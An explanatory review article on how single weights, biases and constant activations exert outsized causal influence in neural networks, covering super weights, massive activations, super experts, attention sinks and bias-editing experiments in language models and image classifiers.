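# Single weights and biases with outsized causal influence in neural networks

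## What does it mean for one parameter to have leverage?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called parameters. During training, an algorithm changes the parameters in small steps until the network does some task well, such as labelling images or predicting the next word of a text. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of parameters, and changing any one of them usually makes almost no difference. In some language models, however, deleting a single weight, called a super weight, makes the model generate gibberish, and adding one constant vector at one layer can change the output on almost every prompt.

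Whether a parameter has outsized influence depends on how we measure it. Removing a parameter, changing it slightly and retraining it are different experiments, and the same parameter can have the largest effect in one and no effect in another.

### The parts of a network

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function φ:

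z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

h = φ(z)

Here b is the unit's scalar bias, z is its pre-activation and h is its activation. A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which outputs zero for every negative z. Raising b by δ changes z by δ on every input, but raising w₁ by δ changes z by δx₁, which is zero when x₁ is zero.

A layer's bias vector contains one scalar bias for each unit. In a large model, the vector has thousands of entries, so a finding about the whole vector is much weaker evidence about any one entry than a finding about a single scalar bias, and a finding about the bias vectors at every layer is weaker still.

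Most of the evidence on outsized parameters comes from transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a running sum: the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far. A layer's depth is its place in that sequence. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) gives the usual update in compact form, with N for normalisation:

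u = x + Attention(N(x))

x′ = u + FeedForward(N(u))

Layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, so a constant that one layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. Normalisation limits the constant's effect. The common version, RMS normalisation, divides the stream vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. A block therefore responds to the stream's direction and hardly at all to its length, and adding a vector of fixed size changes the direction of a short stream more than that of a long one.

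Feed-forward blocks come in two main forms. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, the block computes W_out φ(W_in v + b_in) + b_out, as Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, write it out, so it has a bias vector before the nonlinear function and another after it. Newer models mostly use a form named SwiGLU:

FeedForward(v) = W_down( SiLU(W_gate v) ⊙ (W_up v) )

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU(a) = a / (1 + e⁻ᵃ) is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The SiLU factor acts as a gate that blocks the signal from W_up where the factor is close to zero and lets it through where the factor is large.

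That formula has no bias. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) lists this as one difference between GPT-2, which has bias vectors in all its layers, and Meta's LLaMA models, which leave them out. The normalisation step in recent models such as Llama 4 and Qwen3 often lacks a bias too, according to *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026). An experimenter who wants to add a constant at one layer of such a model has to insert the parameter first. Inserting it with a value of zero doesn't change the function the model computes. The distinction between weights and biases is also not firm. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can fold every bias into the weights by adding a coordinate that always equals one. By the same reasoning, a weight whose input barely varies behaves like a bias.

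### Why changing a parameter is evidence about causes

Suppose an activation is high whenever a language model refuses a request. The activation might cause the refusal, or something earlier in the network might cause both. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to apply computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder to neural networks. Observed associations are on the lowest rung and cannot distinguish between these explanations. An experimenter can distinguish between them with an intervention, which means setting the activation to a chosen value, without otherwise altering the computation, and checking whether refusals change.

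Researchers can measure a single parameter's effect by intervening on it. They copy the network, change that parameter in the copy, and run both networks on the same inputs with any random sampling held fixed. Nothing else differs between the runs, so the change caused any difference in the output. Correlation can't isolate this effect, because a parameter has only one value within a trained network. Its value varies across separately trained networks, but so do the values of all the other parameters. Researchers could also test whether large weights tend to matter more than small ones, but that wouldn't show how much a particular weight matters.

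*Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues, 2023) defines the effect of a set of weights w in an image classifier as the output with w = u₁ minus the output with w = u₀, with all other weights unchanged. In the experiments, u₀ was the trained value and u₁ was either zero or a scaled-down copy of u₀. Each intervention changed all the outgoing weights of one unit together, so the results concern a vector of weights rather than a single weight. Removing the weights and scaling them down gave largely the same results. Over 1,000 runs with different scaling factors, between 98% and 100% of the important units turned up every time. This is reassuring for small classifiers but doesn't guarantee the same agreement for a single parameter in a language model.

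An intervention shows only how a particular edit changed a particular measure, on average, over the inputs tested. It does not show that the edited part is *the* mechanism for a behaviour, since other parts might produce the same behaviour too. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and judged that about half had wording that could suggest more than the evidence supported. That fraction is rough, because this was a pilot study and it relied on mapping common verbs such as "encodes" to rungs of the ladder.

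### Sensitivity, leverage and ablation

Let m be a number that summarises the network's output over a fixed set of inputs, such as the average probability of the correct next token. Let θ be one parameter, and let m(θ) be the value of m as θ varies and all other parameters keep their trained values. Three quantities describe the effect of θ on m.

- Sensitivity is the derivative ∂m/∂θ, the rate at which m changes under a very small change in θ.
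- Leverage is the finite effect m(θ + δ) − m(θ) of a change of stated size δ.
- The ablation effect is m(0) − m(θ), the result of setting the parameter to zero.

Ablation by zeroing is thus a special case of leverage, with δ = −θ. Experimenters who ablate an *activation* often replace it with its average over many inputs, which disturbs the network less than zeroing does. A parameter has no such average because it does not vary with the input. The nearest equivalent is to take its value from another network. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copies selected weights into a base model from a version of that model further trained to follow instructions.

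Cost explains why sensitivity is so popular. A single backward pass through the network yields the derivative for every parameter, whereas an exact intervention needs a forward pass for each component, as *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes. For small changes the derivative predicts leverage well, since

m(θ + δ) − m(θ) ≈ δ × ∂m/∂θ

Sun and colleagues use this estimate to screen individual neurons, which are too numerous to test one by one. They keep the exact replacement for attention heads and for checking the leading candidates. The derivative with respect to a parameter is the limit of a real intervention as the change shrinks to zero. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes gradient methods as resting on statistical correlation, which seems mistaken for derivatives of this kind. However, such a derivative describes only the effect of small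 changes from the trained value.

### An example with one unit

A parameter can have leverage even when the output's sensitivity to it, measured by the derivative, is zero. Suppose a unit has one input, a weight of 1 and a bias of −1, so that h = ReLU(x − 1), and the network outputs 10h. At x = 0.9, the pre-activation is −0.1 and the output is 0. A tiny increase in the bias leaves the pre-activation negative and the output at 0, so the derivative with respect to the bias is zero. But raising the bias to −0.8 makes the pre-activation 0.1 and the output 1.

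Other inputs to the same unit give other answers:

| Input x | Output at bias −1 | Derivative with respect to the bias | Change when the bias rises by 0.2 | Change when the bias becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +9 |
| 2.0 | 10 | 10 | +2 | +10 |

A statement that this bias "has high leverage" is therefore incomplete until it names three things.

A parameter's leverage depends on the set of inputs, the size of the change, and the measure of its effect. If all inputs looked like 0.5, changing the parameter by 0.2 would do nothing. At x = 0.9, raising the parameter by 0.05 has no effect, raising it by 0.2 increases the output by 1, and raising it by 0.5 increases the output by 4. Over the three inputs in the table, the average derivative is about 3.3, which predicts an average change of about 0.67 for a rise of 0.2, but the true average is 1. The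 size of a change also has no absolute meaning, because rescaling a network's parameters can leave its function unchanged. If the output feeds a decision with a threshold at 5, moving it from 0 to 1 changes no decision, so the leverage on that measure is zero.

The problem with flat regions has long been known in research on attribution, which tries to divide an output among the inputs responsible for it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at the top assigns no credit to x. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) take a single ReLU with a bias of −10 and score each contribution as gradient times value. The bias scores 0 just below x = 10 and −10 just above it, although the output has hardly moved.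 Setting the bias to zero would raise the output by about 10 in both cases, so the score has the right magnitude just above the threshold but misses the whole effect just below it.

Smooth activation functions reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. SiLU has a slope of zero at its lowest point, where the pre-activation is about −1.28, so sensitivity there is zero. But raising the pre-activation by 2 from that point increases the unit's output from about −0.28 to 0.48.

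### Needed, controlling, trainable

Published work makes three kinds of claim about influential parameters. A parameter is *needed* if ablating it severely degrades measured performance. It is a *control point* if adjusting it changes a chosen behaviour predictably and leaves other behaviour mostly intact. It is *trainable* if optimising it while every other parameter is frozen improves the network. These properties are easy to confuse, but none implies either of the others.

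A language model could have one scalar s that multiplies all the scores from which it computes next-token probabilities. Setting s to zero makes every token equally likely and destroys the text, so s is necessary. But the ranking of tokens is the same for any positive s, so a model that always picks the top token writes the same text at s = 0.5 as at s = 2. Changing s cannot steer that text towards a topic or a tone, and training s alone cannot make the top choice correct more often.

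Another example is a scalar bias on the score for the token "yes", with a trained value of zero. Ablating it changes nothing, because it is already zero. Raising it by c multiplies the odds of "yes" against every other token by eᶜ on every prompt and leaves the odds among the other tokens unchanged. The bias is close to an ideal control point at that step of the output, even though the network does not depend on it.

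The ReLU example also shows that a parameter can control the output even when gradient descent can't train it. Suppose the only training input is x = 0.9 and the correct output is 1. Setting the bias to −0.8 by hand solves the task, but gradient descent leaves the bias at −1 because the derivative there is zero.

There is good evidence from real models that parameters can be trainable without being needed, although it concerns whole vectors at every layer, not single scalars. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) inserted one vector at the end of every layer, froze all the original weights, and trained only the new vectors by rewarding correct answers to maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 66.0% to 87.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, which matched the score from training all the model's weights. Across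 eight pairings of model and training set, the result was often close to full training and sometimes better, though in a few cases it fell about six points short. The original model cannot need these vectors because it does not contain them, but the retrained model does need them, since deleting them restores the original. The experiments measured only accuracy in maths, so they do not show how the vectors affect other behaviour or whether they are a control point.

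The number of parameters does not determine trainability, either. In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) trained bias vectors in all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, 100,352 parameters in total, using the model's own majority answers in place of correct ones. Accuracy on 4,500 maths problems outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 70.9%. They then trained the bias vector of one layer at a time, for nine layers. These vectors had the same number of parameters but differed widely in how much they helped. The improvement correlated with the squared length of the gradient within the vector (rank correlation 0.917). Their theory explains this for small steps, since the guaranteed improvement from one step of size η is η/2 times that squared length. For a single scalar, the squared length is the squared sensitivity, so the guarantee vanishes in a flat region even where leverage is high.

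Redundancy complicates the question of whether a parameter is needed. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network equivalent to y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂). With both inputs at 1, the output is 1. It stays at 1 if either input is removed, but drops to 0 if both are. Removing the weights that carry those inputs has the same effect. An experimenter who tested the weights one at a time would conclude that neither is needed, which is true of each weight alone but misleading, because the network needs at least one of them. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) cites an argument that ablation can understate a component's role, and another that patching, which copies in an activation from another run, can overstate it.

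Finding an influential part is also a separate task from adjusting it. CARE, the 2022 repair method mentioned above, ranks hidden units by the causal effect of setting their activations, keeps the top 10%, and then searches for new values of the parameters attached to them. On image classifiers with a planted backdoor (a hidden trigger that forces an attacker's chosen label), the repair cut the trigger's success rate from over 98% to under 1% and kept the classifier's accuracy. The ranking narrowed the search, but the evidence of control came from the search itself and the accuracy check afterwards.

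### Changing a parameter and changing an activation

Much research on the internals of language models intervenes on activations. In one intervention, Variengien and Winsor run a model on one text but replace the residual stream at a single layer and token position with the value it had there on a different text. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and the edit does not carry over to the next prompt.

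A change to a parameter acts on every input and at every token position. Adding a constant to the bias vector of layer 10, for example, adds it to the residual stream at every token in the prompt and every token the model generates. Attention in later layers draws on earlier positions, so the change affects the final token both directly and through the tokens before it. Adding a fixed "steering vector" to the stream at every position is the same as changing a bias vector, provided the experimenter never switches it off.

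This reach makes parameters attractive to edit but hard to edit safely. An activation patch that fixes one answer gives evidence about that answer, but a parameter change that fixes it may also break others, which only a test on a broad set of inputs will show. The average effect across those inputs can mislead, because a change that raises the measure on half of them and lowers it equally on the rest has zero average leverage despite considerably affecting each one.

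The two kinds of intervention can also point to different places in the network. A block whose activation matters a great deal may only be amplifying a signal from an earlier block, in which case its own parameters do not hold the ability being studied. Sun and colleagues built *Weight Patching* to separate these cases. They replaced whole attention heads or feed-forward neurons with all their attached weights, far more than one scalar, and measured how much of the trained model's internal signal for following instructions this restored. The weights that restored the signal best were mainly in shallow layers, while activation tests picked out attention heads in the middle layers, which gather the signal and pass it on. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also notes that a piece of a weight matrix can interact strongly with the activations at its own layer but have its effect suppressed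 by other pieces downstream, so a strong local response does not prove that the piece matters to the output.

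## Why can removing one weight make a language model collapse?

The clearest case of a single indispensable weight comes from Llama-7B, a Meta language model with about seven billion parameters. Yu, Wang and colleagues set one weight, which they call the super weight, to zero and tested the model without retraining it in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024). They measured perplexity on two text datasets, WikiText-2 and C4, and accuracy on seven question sets, with no worked examples in the prompts. For comparison, they kept the super weight and zeroed the 7,000 other weights with the largest magnitudes, some of them larger than the super weight.

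| Version of Llama-7B | Mean accuracy (%) | WikiText-2 perplexity | C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.11 | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 69.22 | 6.08 | 7.57 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.14 | 1,211.11 | 763.65 |

The comparison edit removed far more from the model than the test edit did, so the size of the edit cannot explain the collapse. Yu and colleagues describe the remaining accuracy as guessing, which is roughly right, since they estimate that guessing would average about 30%. The losses depended on the type of question. Accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5% on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, and from 78.7% to 59.9% on PIQA, which offers two options per question.

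Removing one scalar makes Llama-7B collapse, but many models have several of these super weights. Yu and colleagues list one each for Llama-7B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two for OLMo-1B, four for OLMo-7B and six for Phi-3-mini. Every listed weight is in a down-projection, the matrix W_down at the end of a feed-forward block. Most are in the first few layers, although OLMo-7B has one in the 25th of its 32 layers. In the two instruction-tuned models they checked, the super weights had the same coordinates as in the original models.

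Increasing a super weight affects the model far less than removing it. Yu and colleagues multiplied the super weights by factors of up to 3, and the best factor raised Llama-7B's mean accuracy from 70.12% to 70.51% and Mistral-7B's from 74.05% to 74.09%. They chose each model's best factor using the same mean accuracy they reported, so these small gains may be partly due to the selection.

### A replication at the original coordinates

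*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the removal in five models. Its main accuracy test, ARC-Easy, has four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Weights zeroed | WikiText-2 perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
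| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → diverged | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → diverged | 80.8% → 25.1% |

This strongly supports the original finding, but only the Mistral-7B result concerns a single scalar. The origin of some coordinates is also unclear. In their results table, Subramanian and colleagues credit all the coordinates to Yu and colleagues, but the 2024 directory has no entry for Llama-3-8B, and Subramanian and colleagues write in their methods section that they chose the OLMo weights by magnitude.

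OLMo-7B kept most of its accuracy even though its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold. The test compares the model's perplexity on four fixed answers and picks the lowest, so a model can still rank the right answer first when it can no longer write a sentence. In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest-magnitude down-projection weights and found no measurable effect. Large magnitude therefore doesn't reliably identify a super weight, and those models may or may not have super weights elsewhere.

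### From one weight to one huge activation

A super weight has its effect because it multiplies an unusually large number. Call the vector that W_down multiplies in a SwiGLU block the gated activations, a. Coordinate j of the block's output is

y_j = Σ_k W_jk a_k

where W_jk is an entry of W_down. Usually, thousands of modest products contribute to this sum. In the third layer of Llama-7B, however, the gated activation a₇₀₀₃ is very large at one token, typically the first in the prompt. The weight that carries it to coordinate 3968 is also large, and their product swamps the other terms:

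y₃₉₆₈ ≈ W₃₉₆₈,₇₀₀₃ × a₇₀₀₃

The result is a massive activation. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had described these outliers earlier that year, without tracing them to a particular weight. *House of Cards* (2024) traced them to the gated activations of a feed-forward block. Yu and colleagues tested the causal link by zeroing the super weight, which cut the massive activation by 75%, so the remaining quarter must come from elsewhere in the network.

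Only a few tokens set this off, for reasons that Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out for Llama 2 7B. At these tokens the SiLU function returns its input almost unchanged, as it does for any large positive number (SiLU(5) is about 4.97). Each gated activation is then close to a product of two weighted sums:

a_k ≈ (g_k · v)(u_k · v)

Here g_k and u_k are the k-th rows of W_gate and W_up. For the few values of k that matter, the two rows point in nearly the same direction, so the product is nearly proportional to the square of one weighted sum. Doubling the input's component along that direction roughly quadruples the gated activation, and an unusually large entry of W_down then amplifies it further.

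The first token aligns very reliably with the critical direction. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. The attention block therefore applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each of Llama 2 7B's 32,000 vocabulary items in first position, 31,887 produced massive activations. The share was above 98% in all seven models they tested. Mistral-7B, which was not among the seven, is an exception. *House of Cards* reports that the model's massive activations appear at the first delimiter, such as a full stop, unless the prompt opens with a special beginning-of-text token.

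SwiGLU makes this amplification efficient but isn't essential to it. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several seven-billion-parameter models from scratch, the largest activation reached 3,818 with SwiGLU. It still reached 637 in a model with only attention blocks, where it built up gradually over many layers.

The skip connections, which form the residual stream, carry the massive activation through the later layers. In the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues examined, middle blocks typically added values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the affected coordinates. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, the massive activation enters at block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer, and block 62 cancels it by adding a value of similar size and opposite sign. Yu and colleagues place that model's super weight in the second layer too. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also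 finds that massive activations emerge abruptly within one layer and then keep a stable direction.

The super weight lowers the probability that the model outputs stopwords, common words with little content. Yu and colleagues averaged next-token probabilities over 500 LAMBADA prompts and found that zeroing Llama-7B's super weight roughly doubled the probability of "the", and made the full stop about five times as likely and the comma about ten times as likely. After the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the model's top choice was "the", at 9.0%.

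This step in the account is the least certain because Yu and colleagues measured the change in the output but did not trace how a massive activation leads later blocks to produce fewer stopwords. Suppressing stopwords might be a specific function of the super weight. Alternatively, a damaged model might predict frequent tokens whenever it can't use the context, in which case other kinds of damage would have a similar effect.

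### How much of the collapse does the massive activation explain?

The super weight seems to act only partly through the massive activation. Yu and colleagues zeroed the weight in Llama-7B, then restored the activation to its original value at the layer where it first appears. Mean accuracy rose from 35.14% to 50.09% according to their table, or to 49.94% according to their text, so restoring the activation recovered about 42% or 43% of the lost accuracy.

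The true figure may be lower, because the restored model's scores on two of the seven question sets, HellaSwag and Winogrande, could be copying errors. They match the original model's scores to the second decimal place, which is surprising for a model with a WikiText-2 perplexity of 721. Without those two sets, the restoration recovers about 31% of the loss.

Perplexity gives a still lower estimate. It is the exponential of the average prediction error per token, so it is fairer to compare logarithms. On that scale, reducing WikiText-2 perplexity from 1,211 to 721 undoes only about 10% of the damage, and the share is about the same on C4.

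The super weight therefore acts partly through the massive activation, but this is probably not its main route as measured by perplexity. Yu and colleagues point to another possible route. The super weight affects coordinate 3968 at every token in the prompt, and the restoration repaired only the massive activation, so small errors at the other tokens could account for the rest of the loss. They did not test this directly by restoring the coordinate at those tokens.

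### Massive activations as hidden biases

The 2024 paper on massive activations counts an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. It found them in many models, including LLaMA2 and LLaMA3 models, Phi-2, Mistral-7B, MPT-7B and Falcon-7B. In LLaMA2 models, setting the massive activations to zero badly damaged performance, but replacing them with their average over many inputs did little harm. The models depended on the activations' typical values rather than on how they varied between inputs, so the activations acted like biases.

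Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated both interventions on a much wider range of models. They changed the massive activations at one layer and left the parameters alone. These are some of their WikiText perplexities:

| Model | Original | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,976.89 | 5.13 |
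| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | about 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Massive activations can be replaced with their mean in all five models, so they are close to constant in each, but only some of the models depend on them. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would collapse. Models whose activations rose sharply in the early layers and then stayed flat tended to suffer worse damage, though there were exceptions. A massive activation is therefore weak evidence that a model has a super weight.

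A near-constant value in one coordinate can affect every later block because of normalisation. Suppose the residual stream at the first token has 4,096 coordinates, all of size 1 except one of size 1,000. The root mean square is about 15.7, so RMS normalisation turns the large coordinate into about 63.9 and the others into about 0.06. The next block therefore receives nearly the same vector whatever the token was. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of tokens with massive activations varied before the block that creates the activations and pointed in almost identical directions after it. They describe the result as an implicit parameter, since later blocks receive it as a constant.

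If massive activations stand in for missing biases, a model with suitable biases shouldn't need them. The 2024 paper tested this on GPT-2 by giving each attention head an extra learned key vector and value vector, and massive activations no longer formed. Owen and colleagues retrained GPT-2 with the same addition and also found much smaller activations. In a LLaMA-style model with one billion parameters, however, the largest activation was about the same with the extra vectors (1,512) as without them (1,416). The claim that massive activations act like biases therefore holds for more models than the claim that they form because the architecture lacks biases.

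### Super experts

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) identified a few experts whose outputs create the massive activations, then skipped those experts whenever the router selected them (*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, ICLR 2026). This removes far more than one scalar, because each expert consists of whole weight matrices.

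| Model | Experts removed | Mean accuracy before and after (%) | After removing as many random experts (%) | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.22 → 55.00 | 70.36 | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.27 → 43.90 | 60.30 | 6.31 → 10.75 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.84 → 49.38 | 67.82 | 3.84 → 6.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.64 → 1.81 | 75.53 | 3.33 → 5.18 |

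DeepSeek-R1's accuracy looks far worse because Su and colleagues gave it different tests, made up of difficult problems in science, mathematics and programming that require long written reasoning. With the same three experts missing, Qwen3 kept over three quarters of its accuracy on the ordinary question sets, but in its reasoning mode its MATH-500 score fell from 88.0% to 1.4%. On nearly every MATH-500 problem, the damaged models repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, so a modest rise in perplexity can accompany a total failure at long tasks.

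Removing random experts from the same layers did almost no harm either. This control rules out depth as the explanation, but the router gives the super experts exceptionally high scores at the first token, which it doesn't do for random experts. A stricter control would remove other experts that the router regularly selects for the first token.

In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for individual super weights inside the experts. Zeroing one weight in each of Qwen3's three super experts made its text incoherent, while the other mixture-of-experts models in the sample stayed coherent after the same treatment. Wesel suggests that balancing the load across experts usually prevents any one weight from becoming indispensable, and that Qwen3 is an exception because it balances the load over larger batches of text, but does not test this idea.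 The evidence is also informal, since the sample outputs came from an unusually random setting, used because the damaged Qwen3 often ended its message immediately at ordinary settings.

### Do super weights produce attention sinks?

The token with the massive activation often becomes an attention sink, which means that many attention heads give it most of their weight even though it has little relevant content. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to put its weight somewhere. Its output at position t splits into two parts:

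output_t = Σ_(sink tokens) p_i v_i + Σ_(other tokens) p_i v_i

Here p_i is the attention given to token i and v_i is that token's value vector. Owen and colleagues explain in their summary of the 2024 work that the first part is nearly the same at every position. It therefore acts as a constant that the head adds to the stream.

Yu and colleagues found that attention sinks persisted after they removed the super weights, even though the models' quality collapsed. They had expected the removal to destroy the sinks and the loss of the sinks to harm the models. If this result is right, losing the sinks cannot be what causes the collapse in those models, but they report it only in a short appendix without figures.

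In mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, Su and colleagues attribute the damage to lost attention to the first token, which fell by about 90% across the layers when they removed the three super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B. Wesel zeroed only the individual weights, also found less attention to the first token, and concluded that the relationship depends on the architecture.

The two sides also removed different amounts of the massive activation. Su and colleagues eliminated it, while zeroing Llama-7B's super weight left a quarter of it. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, cutting the large coordinate from 1,000 to 250 changes its normalised value only from 63.9 to 62.0. Later attention blocks would still receive a vector dominated by the same coordinate, so the sink could survive. This explanation is a conjecture. Researchers could test it by reducing a super weight in steps while measuring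 the sink.

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment on an activation. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the experimenters varied one coordinate of the first token just before the feed-forward block that creates the massive activations. At the coordinate's normal value of 8.81, the first token received 89% of the attention in the next block, averaged over heads and positions. That share stayed near 89% for every value down to −2.5. At −7.5 and below, the massive activations disappeared and the share dropped to about 46%. The sink therefore depended partly on whether the massive activations formed.

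Models trained under other conditions can have strong sinks without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with an additional normalisation step at the end of each block, which cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. Sinks remained almost as common by their measure (44.7%, down from 46.0%), and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. When they instead replaced normalisation with a bounded function applied to each coordinate separately, the largest activation was 153 and the sink measure rose to 61.0%. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites another training method, which weakens the gradients that reach the value vectors. It also shrank the massive activations while the sinks remained.

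These experiments changed how the models were trained, so the models could learn other ways to perform the same function. A model that is already trained cannot adapt this way when someone zeroes one of its weights. Massive activations can therefore be necessary in LLaMA-2-7B even though a similar model trained with different normalisation can work without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues did not report whether their modified models still had super weights, so it remains open whether preventing massive activations would also prevent the collapse.

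## How can a constant added at one layer change the output on every input?

A massive activation or a bias contributes nearly the same amount on every input, so it can affect every output, though not necessarily by much. The size of the change depends on how many units the constant pushes across a threshold and whether those units' effects add up or cancel.

### One bias acts at every token

Suppose the token positions in the test inputs are numbered from 1 to T. Let z_t be a single unit's pre-activation at position t, and let x_t1 be its first input there. Raising the bias b raises every z_t by the same amount, while the effect of raising the weight w₁ depends on x_t1.

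The chain rule gives the sensitivity. Let e_t be the unit's error signal at position t, which means the derivative of the output measure m with respect to z_t. It includes any effect that reaches later positions through attention. Then

∂m/∂b = e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T

∂m/∂w₁ = e₁x₁₁ + e₂x₂₁ + … + e_T x_T1

The bias's sensitivity is the plain sum of the error signals over all token positions. These signals can cancel, so the sum may be close to zero even though the bias affects every position.

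### Inputs near a threshold

Adding the same constant to the pre-activation on every input can change the output by different amounts on different inputs. In the earlier example with one ReLU unit, raising the bias by δ has no effect when the pre-activation is below −δ, but it switches the unit from off to on when the pre-activation is between −δ and zero.

The number of inputs in that band depends on how the pre-activations are distributed. Suppose they are normally distributed with mean −1.5 and standard deviation 1, so the unit is on at 6.7% of positions. Raising the bias by 0.5 increases that share to 15.9%, and raising the bias by 1.5 increases it to 50%. Lowering the bias by 0.5 only reduces the share to 2.3%, because a unit that is usually off has few positions left where it can switch off.

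Similarly, adding a constant to a token's score changes its probability on every prompt, but changes it most when the prediction was close to begin with. Adding 1 raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises 99% only to 99.6% and 1% only to 2.7%.

A constant also has more effect on a sum when the other terms are small. *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (2022) compared image classifiers with and without biases while multiplying the pixel values by smaller and smaller numbers. In a ReLU network without biases, all the scores shrink in proportion to the pixel values, so the top class never changes. In a network with biases, the scores approach those for a blank image. Both kinds had similar accuracy at normal contrast, but the classifiers with biases generally did worse as the contrast fell. Training them on dimmed images didn't solve the problem when the pixel values were multiplied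 by factors such as 0.001.

Biases matter at normal contrast too. Near any given input, a ReLU network behaves like a linear function w·x + b, where b combines the effects of the biases in all the layers. Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, found that b contributes non-negligibly to correct predictions.

### Experiments on a single bias

Few experiments change a single scalar bias in a trained network, and the clearest ones use small image classifiers. *SNIFF* (2020) traces them to *Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2017), which studied attackers who can corrupt the numbers in a device's memory. Raising one bias in the output layer favours the corresponding class on every image, as *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains. The attack is harder in a hidden layer. According to *An Overview of Laser Injection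 against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021), it works there only with ReLU units and requires a very large change to the bias. This is probably because a ReLU unit's activation can grow until it outweighs all the others, whereas a sigmoid unit's activation can never exceed 1.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Sneaking Attack*, showed that such a change gives little control. They tried to make a classifier of handwritten digits assign chosen wrong labels to chosen images by editing only its last layer. Changing two biases was enough to mislabel one image as intended, and changing four was enough for two images. With four or more images, editing the biases always failed. Editing the weights succeeded every time, but required changing 236 weights for one image and 1,644 for eight.

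The failure occurs because changing the biases in the last layer shifts each class's score by a fixed amount on every image. Suppose the attacker wants image p in class A and image q in class B. Let D be the score for A minus the score for B. The change adds the same constant k to D on both images, so the attacker needs D(p) + k > 0 and D(q) + k < 0. Both can hold only if D(p) was already greater than D(q). Each extra image with a different target adds more conditions, and eventually they conflict.

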